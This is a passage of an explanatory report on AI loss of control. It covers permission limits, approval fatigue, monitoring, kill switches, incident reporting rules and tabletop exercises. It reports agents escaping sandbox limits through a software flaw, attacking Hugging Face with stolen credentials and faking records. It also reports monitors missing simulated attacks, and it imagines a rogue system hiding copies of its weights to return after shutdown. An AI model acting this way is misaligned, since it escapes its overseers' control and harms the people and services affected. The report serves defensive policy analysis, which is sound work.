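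Stix and colleagues illustrate the method with an AI system that reads, summarises and answers a person's email. The initial plan gives it access to the inbox, the calendar, the internet and all the user's files, with permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. The table lists their suggestions for reducing this access and these permissions, along with the likely drawback of each.

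| Limit | What it prevents | What the user loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No internet access | Opening accounts or sending data out through websites | The assistant can't look up a train time |
| Archiving messages instead of deleting them | Permanent loss of correspondence | Almost nothing |
| Access to one folder, which only the user can fill | Attaching a confidential file from elsewhere on the computer | The user has to move files there first |
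| Approval before sending | Leaks, mistakes and unwanted promises | Much of the time that the assistant saves |
| A calendar that shows only free and busy times | Revealing private appointments | The assistant can't tell a hospital visit from a lunch that could move |
| Memory of the current email thread only | Passing one contact's information to another | The assistant can't use what the user agreed elsewhere |
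| No downloads, or only small files of safer types | Infecting the computer | The user has to open other attachments personally |

Archiving offers the best trade-off, because it prevents an irreversible mistake with almost no downside. Removing internet access helps more than it seems to, because a system can do more with an inbox and a web browser together than with each separately. Many websites confirm new accounts and reset forgotten passwords by email, so a system with both could open accounts in the user's name or take over existing ones. Mythos 5 needed an email address before it could publish its malicious package on PyPI.

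The example leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. This is a serious gap for an email assistant, since anyone can write to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks as a way round authorisation, because the system acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. Least privilege still helps. If the assistant can open only one folder, an attacker who takes it over can steal only what is in that folder and in the messages the assistant can see.

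Stix and colleagues conclude that their imaginary assistant isn't in a high-stakes context. That is reasonable for one inbox, but one of the scenarios whose cost they estimated involves an email assistant that makes millions of people anxious. Their checklist covers one deployment at a time, so a product that does a little harm in each of a million inboxes could pass.

Some people would refuse to use such an assistant. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 58.9 per cent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

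### The checklist and the electricity grid

The email example is an easy test because the task is small and doesn't change. The imaginary grid company's agent is a harder one because its job grew for ten years. The table applies the main questions from Apollo's checklist to three stages.

| Question | Year 1: drafts purchase orders | Year 6: drafts schedules that staff check | Year 10: schedules the grid alone |
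| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the context high-stakes? | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| Does the job require each permission? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could a failure spread to other systems? | Hardly | Yes, if staff miss it | Yes, to hospitals, water and telephones |
| Could the agent manipulate staff into giving it more access? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Do the risks outweigh the benefits? | No | Probably not | Perhaps, but removing the agent would cause blackouts |

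In year six, the answer to the first question depends on how much protection twelve schedulers provide. Stix and colleagues offer no measure for this. Their open questions include which measures to use and which affordances and permissions a high-stakes use strictly requires.

The second row is the most misleading, because least privilege limits the agent's access to what the task needs but doesn't limit the task itself. By year ten, the grid needs far more settings a day than people could check, so permission to send schedules without approval is strictly necessary. The company could have followed the principle every year and still ended up dependent on its agent.

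Answering the question about manipulation requires knowing what the agent is capable of, which is the problem the framework was meant to avoid. The last question is difficult because the checklist doesn't specify whose risks and benefits count. The company gains from lower staff costs, while the whole country would suffer from a blackout.

It would also help to ask who would do the work if the company withdrew this permission in a year's time, and how soon they could start. In year eight, the company would have needed schedulers, who might have taken a year to hire and train. That would have been a good reason to keep the ones it had.

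### How limits wear away

A sensible limit can weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. Managers at the grid company approved each new permission separately, and no one had to approve them all together. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorising AI agents and identified two main unsolved problems. One is bounding aggregation, or what separately permitted actions can add up to, and the other is enforcing rules at the moment an agent acts.

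Approval also becomes routine. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 per cent of participants said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so these figures are rough and may well understate how careless people are.

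Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention. Better evidence comes from a test by the company, reported by the website Hyrax, in which testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent). They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. If the two made their mistakes independently, adding a person after the automated reviewer would lower the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11 per cent to only about 9.5 per cent.

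Many people avoid approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that turns them all off, though the company calls this setting unsafe in most situations. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

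Even an attentive person may not understand a request. In 31 of the 105 reports, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever commands the script contains. A system could exploit this to gain more access. Stix and colleagues therefore suggest deciding in advance whether an email assistant may ask for more access. They think that if it can't ask, the risk that it will manipulate the user into granting more is probably low.

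Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem of constant requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or using an automated reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for most rules, which brought the requests back, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

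People may be better at reviewing larger decisions than smaller ones. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably poor rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people read plans. A company could therefore ask staff for fewer approvals, and only for actions that are hard to undo.

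AI agents may also act on approvals that are out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) cites an example from the security organisation OWASP. A purchasing agent gets approval for an order, its user then lowers the spending limit, and the agent completes the order under the old approval. OWASP calls this workflow authorisation drift. Requiring frequent renewals may be a poor remedy, because people who must renew too many permissions may tire of it and grant broad, permanent ones.

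Years without accidents make all this worse. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations may treat such a record as a reason to relax a safety rule, when the rule may have prevented accidents or the organisations may just have been lucky.

### Access that lapses when conditions change

The simplest way to stop approvals from lasting indefinitely is to give them an expiry date. Continuous authorisation goes further by making a system's access depend on whether the reasons for granting it still hold. In Shajari's version, a person sets the maximum authority an agent can have, and software adjusts the agent's authority within that limit according to the evidence that the agent can do its job under current conditions.

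Sound evidence about how an AI system behaves may not apply when conditions change. If a company has tested a trading agent thoroughly in calm markets, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in a crash. In a crash, the software would therefore lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval for each trade or allow it only to make recommendations. It could restore the agent's authority when the evidence applied again. A new version of the agent wouldn't automatically inherit the old version's authority.

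An agent may have orders waiting when its authority changes, so Shajari gives each state of authority a number. Suppose the software approves an order under number 41 and then cuts the agent's trading limit, which changes the number to 42. When the order is about to be executed, the system rejects it because its number is out of date. The agent has to apply again under the new limit.

Shajari's prototype rejected such outdated orders, but only in a simulated trading system, so the result is weak evidence about other uses. The method also depends on the software detecting that conditions have changed, so a change in something nobody thought to measure won't reduce the agent's authority.

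On the imaginary grid, the agent could be allowed to send schedules unchecked only when the weather resembled the mild winters in its training data. When forecasters predicted a cold, windless evening, the software would send the schedule to people for checking. Suspending the agent's permission in this way is safe only while someone else can do the work. In year eight, five schedulers could check the schedule, though they might miss a lot. By year ten, nobody would be left to check it, and suspending the permission could itself black out the country.

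### Finding where control can fail

Engineers can look for this kind of trap in advance with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety-critical industries that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI. They list the losses to prevent, map who controls what, identify instructions that could be unsafe, and then work out why each might occur.

An instruction can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to a scheduler's power to override the grid agent in year eight.

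| How the override fails | What happens | A possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent relies on power stations that are closed | The screen shows costs but not closures |
| Someone gives it when it isn't needed | A scheduler cancels a sound schedule and causes a shortage | The scheduler is thinking of the old grid, with sixty power stations |
| It comes at the wrong time | It corrects a five-minute period that is already over | The agent acts faster than people can read |
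| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The agent resumes work before anyone has fixed the fault | Running the grid by hand is expensive |

Each cause suggests a remedy that has little to do with permissions, such as a better screen or regular practice. Barrett and colleagues also describe a case where people know they should act but are unwilling to because they depend too heavily on the system. By year ten, the map alone would make the grid company's problem obvious, because no line would run from any person to the schedule.

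STPA also helps with controls that weaken gradually. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson, explain that this often happens as organisations grow complacent or people's understanding of a system goes out of date. They recommend regular audits and a formal review of changes before they take effect. Under such a review, the grid company would have had to justify not replacing its last scheduler.

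No method of this kind can guarantee that engineers will find every danger. Barrett and colleagues tried theirs on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency using AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats, and didn't compare it with other methods. Their method is more promising for a grid operator, whose controls engineers can map, than for an economy in which thousands of companies' agents deal with one another.

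### Competition and more capable systems

The main objection is that these limits won't last, and Stix and colleagues largely concede this. They expect their framework to reduce risk now and in the near future, but perhaps not in the longer run. Competition will push companies and governments to loosen limits that make AI systems less useful, and more capable systems may talk people out of the limits or get round them in ways nobody can foresee.

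Claude Code shows how quickly the commercial pressure can work. Anthropic released automated permission decisions as a preview on 24 March and to all users on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By August they were the default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic reports that business customers who use them complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Those customers may have differed from the rest before they chose the feature, but a company that insisted on manual approval would still have reason to fear falling behind.

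The automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so this loosening wasn't simply a loss of safety. But it means people have handed over the job of granting permission as well as the work itself. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares commercial agents with researchers' proposals, an AI reviewer is often the only alternative to constant requests, and users may have little or no control over it. If an agent and its reviewer come from the same developer, they might also share blind spots.

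The summer's incidents support the worry about capability. OpenAI's agents had no approved route to the internet, but they reached it through a flaw in the software store they needed for their work. A system may therefore have affordances that the organisation hasn't listed, and their number is likely to grow as systems get better at finding flaws. Limits are still worthwhile, because breaking each one takes effort and gives people another chance to notice.

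Cheap limits, such as archiving instead of deleting, will probably stay in place despite competition because nobody gains much by dropping them. Expensive ones, such as keeping schedulers to check the grid agent's work, will probably stay in place only if a regulator imposes them on every company that would otherwise save money by cutting them. But regulation can't stop a system that can get round the limits, and for that case Stix and colleagues also recommend monitoring and emergency plans.

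## Emergency response and recovery

Of the three central playbooks, RAND's covers most fully what to do once the limits on an AI system have failed. In it, Somani and colleagues recommend who should do what to detect a loss of control, escalate the incident and contain the system.

Under the detection proposals, developers and researchers would create standard tests and make them more reliable, and governments would improve information sharing, including about where computing power is located. Openly released models are a particular difficulty because anyone can modify one and run it where nobody is monitoring it.

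Escalation means deciding who must hear about an incident and who takes charge. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write down a procedure and rehearse it regularly. Governments should consider requiring incident reports, and should protect employees who come forward, since employees often learn of incidents first. About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the notes its agents had written to one another. A protected reporting channel would have helped only if the team had understood those notes.

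For containment, they recommend measures that people can use quickly and adapt, along with better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model. Their recommendations have no separate heading for recovery, although it would probably be the longest part of undoing a gradual loss of control.

OpenAI has since adopted an escalation rule. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be acting dangerously. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff had looked at an alert and advised that the test could continue, whereas the new rule requires a pause if staff are unsure. Thirty minutes is also fast enough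 for an attack like the one in July, in which the agents took most of 13 hours to gain administrator-level access.

The rule depends on the monitor raising an alarm. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only 8 all ten times. A pause is also harmless only if nobody needs the agent, and the imaginary grid company would need its scheduling agent in year ten.

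### Taking back what a system holds

Containment stops a system from doing more harm, but taking back lasting power also requires removing whatever would let that system, or another one, start again.

| What people must take back or replace | Easier if | Harder if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | The organisation issued them and kept a list | The system created or found others |
| Money | It is in a bank account, which the bank can freeze | The system holds cryptocurrency or has already paid for what it needs |
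| Computing resources | They are in one data centre with a cooperative owner | They are spread over many companies and countries |
| Network access | The system was only taking a test | Its job requires contact with strangers |
| Remaining copies | The weights never left the developer's servers | Copies may be dormant on machines that nobody is watching |
| Services that people depend on | Trained staff or a simpler system can take over | The staff have gone and the old system no longer exists |

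Some companies sell tools for cutting off an agent's credentials. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account and then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But an operator can block only the credentials it controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used logins belonging to the platform's users, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a search for other outside parties whose exposed credentials the agents had used. In such a case, people outside the company have to cancel the logins, so somebody must find those people and tell them. Withdrawing all of an agent's credentials at once is also safer, because an agent that loses only some of them can use the rest to get more.

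It is easy to cut off computing power to an AI system that runs on one server, but Axios points out that the strongest systems run across many machines, so no single switch would shut them down. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need better protection against attack, and countries would have to agree to build it into every advanced chip. The scheme also couldn't switch off older chips that lack the mechanism.

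Nobody can easily prove that every copy of an AI system is gone. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University imagines a hostile system that splits its weights among thousands of household devices before people contain it. A small program on those devices monitors the news and reassembles the model when it detects reports that officials are lifting the emergency measures. The model then has information about why its last attempt failed. Gruetzemacher concedes that such a system might run extremely slowly. The scenario is a reason to prepare, but it does not describe the present danger, because the evidence that today's models can copy themselves and keep running is thin.

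Replacing services is the hardest part of recovering from a gradual loss of control. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux says people might be unable to recover their influence because they have lost the skills, because the systems are too costly and complicated to remove, or because the systems would have to agree to hand power back. The first two reasons already apply to the grid company in year ten, though its agent has never resisted anyone.

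Dependence also affects whether people should shut an agent down before or after replacing it. They should cut off a hostile agent immediately if nobody needs it, and deal with the consequences later. But if a well-behaved agent runs the grid, they should leave it running for the two years it takes to build a replacement. If an agent were both hostile and indispensable, people would have to either lose a service they need or leave a hostile agent running while they replaced it. Dependence is therefore dangerous even while an agent behaves well, because the agent could later turn hostile.

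### Keeping containment possible and affordable

Gruetzemacher's response plan depends on whether a case is adversarial, where a system works against the people trying to stop it, or accidental, where people lose control because of how systems and institutions interact.

For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like the automatic halts on stock exchanges, which act without waiting for approval and can be reset quickly. For adversarial cases, he recommends escalation. Officials first isolate one system and, if that fails, shut down cloud regions, then disrupt networks and finally cut electricity. Each step needs approval at a higher level and stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The final step could deprive billions of people of food, water or medical care, so he wants officials to take a step only when the incident threatens roughly as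 much damage as the step itself would cause.

A gradual loss of control fits this scheme badly. Gruetzemacher calls it slow capture and classes it as accidental, which would make circuit breakers the remedy. But circuit breakers work when disconnecting the systems involved ends the problem, and on the grid in year ten, disconnecting the agent would cause one. He also wants any compromised breaker to leave systems disconnected, which is right for a trading program but could be disastrous for a country's only scheduler.

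His account of resilience is more useful here because he separates two aims. The first is to keep containment physically possible, however capable AI systems become. For example, power stations would keep manual shutdown controls that no hacker could bypass, and robots would stop unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. People would not have to outwit a superintelligent system if it could win only by breaking physical or mathematical limits. The second aim is to help society withstand the disruption containment would cause, for example with emergency food, secure supplies of medicine and backup power.

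When a shutdown costs less, officials can justify one to prevent a smaller danger. Suppose they suspect that the grid agent has a dangerous fault, and they want to switch it off for a day to check. The grid supplies 20,000 megawatts, so a day's blackout would lose 480,000 megawatt-hours, worth $4.8 billion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the officials are right, switching off is worth it only if the fault would otherwise do more than $48 billion of damage. If six schedulers could keep 90 per cent of the electricity flowing, the day would cost $480 million and that threshold would fall to $4.8 billion, even though the agent would be no safer.

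Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development. That is true of measures that resemble existing ones, such as manual switches at power stations, but less true of paying people for years to stand by. He also admits that it is unclear which organisation could list every way control might become impossible to regain. His suggestion that good preparation might deter a hostile system is more speculative, and he accepts that a system that expected to be replaced soon might take large risks anyway.

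If a hostile AI system has already spread around the world, the options are poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three that the US might be able to use alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools built to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. The pulse could cripple the infrastructure people would need to fight back, and other countries might mistake it for a nuclear attack. An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably be incomplete. The AI tools are speculative and might escape control themselves.

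Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, that countries need to plan together before a crisis, and that the lack of a good remedy makes prevention more important. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his conclusion doesn't cover systems running in a few known places, such as the grid agent.

### What companies must report and what they have promised

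The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, lists California, New York and the EU as the jurisdictions that require companies to report AI incidents. But it says the US has no federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act imposes a general duty to report, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that use it to comply.

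| Text | Binding? | When a developer must report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Yes | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act | Yes | "Without undue delay" after a serious incident, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| EU Code of Practice | Only on companies that sign it | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

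One clause of SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so it wouldn't apply to the Hugging Face attack. Another covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to fake records during a test of hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue that this clause applies.

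The Code's deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to find this out can still report on time. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. A five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July, even though the agents had been getting round restrictions since May.

These duties fall on the companies that develop models. If a grid operator had merely become dependent on a model, neither the operator nor the developer would have an incident to report.

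In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and minimum standards for their internal controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The main proposals in Congress are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which has become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice an incident before the company reported it.

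China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This shows that the authorities take the danger seriously, though it isn't evidence that anyone has worked out how to remove an AI system from a power grid.

### Exercises and the real incidents

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are taking over factories.

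The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait, but if an AI system was responsible, they wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening defences around critical infrastructure. They also wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but didn't know which these were or whether the government could shut them down. Some suggested building physical switches into such machines.

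Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the other 17 were current or former government officials. The exercises are good evidence of which tools such people would look for in a crisis and fail to find, but weaker evidence that those tools would work, because nobody tested them. The scenario also gave participants the answer to their main question after a week.

In July 2026, OpenAI didn't recognise the attackers as its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. Identifying them might have taken much longer if the agents hadn't left stolen credentials where OpenAI could find them.

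When Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. This problem hadn't come up in the exercises. Filters can't easily distinguish studying malicious code from writing it. Developers could fix this with little effort by approving emergency responders in advance.

Similar exercises in Europe exposed the lack of a threshold. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had to deal with criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They couldn't assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer,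 whose interests they were reluctant to damage because the state had funded it. The scenario involved misuse, but the same difficulties would arise in a loss of control.

OpenAI's conduct after the summer gives mixed evidence on whether developers can be relied on. It published a detailed report, paused some work and delayed a new model. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. But *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. If these allegations are true,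 compulsory reports are of limited use unless officials can also inspect a company's records.

The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise in April 2025 gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) concludes that existing ways of handling a crisis may not suit the speed and ambiguity of one driven by AI. A plan can be useful without covering every event, though Huang's doubt is reasonable. In both this exercise and the real incidents, people mainly needed to know whom to call, who could order a shutdown and what to do while they were still unsure.

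### When no emergency arrives

All these plans start when somebody recognises an event as an emergency, which may never happen in a slow loss of control. IST's warning levels could trigger a response, but they would stay at zero for the grid company throughout its ten years.

Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have tried to measure gradual loss of control by modelling how groups make decisions as AI systems join them. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. He and Moon are also developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. This means a new model would prompt an audit, but the staff departures that made the grid company dependent could happen without one being introduced.

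Officials also can't rely on a trend alone to decide when to act. People might override an AI system less often because they have stopped thinking, or because the system has improved. Officials need to agree in advance on a numerical threshold and the action that follows when an organisation crosses it.

A regulator could compare how long an organisation would need before it could run a service without its AI system with how long the public could manage without that service. Suppose hospitals and water companies have enough backup power for three days. In year six, the grid company would need about a day before it could run the grid without its agent, so it would pass. By year eight it would need up to a year and would fail, though it would still have five schedulers who could train others. The regulator wouldn't need to wait for an accident or show that the agent had done anything wrong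 before acting.

The required action should be modest, such as hiring and training staff, because many harmless systems would also fail the test. A bank's decades-old software might be one of them, but an order to prepare a fallback would do the bank little harm. The estimates would have to come from switch-off drills supervised by the regulator, since the company would benefit from optimistic estimates. The number of days would be a political decision, and companies would lobby to raise it.

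This trigger would work best for one essential service at a time. It could miss what Boudreaux calls agenda control, in which people still make every decision but an AI system draws up the options. They would never see the options it left out, and could pass a drill without noticing that any were missing. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it offers. Each year, a government office could similarly write down its own options for a sample of decisions before seeing the system's list, then check which ones the system had left out.
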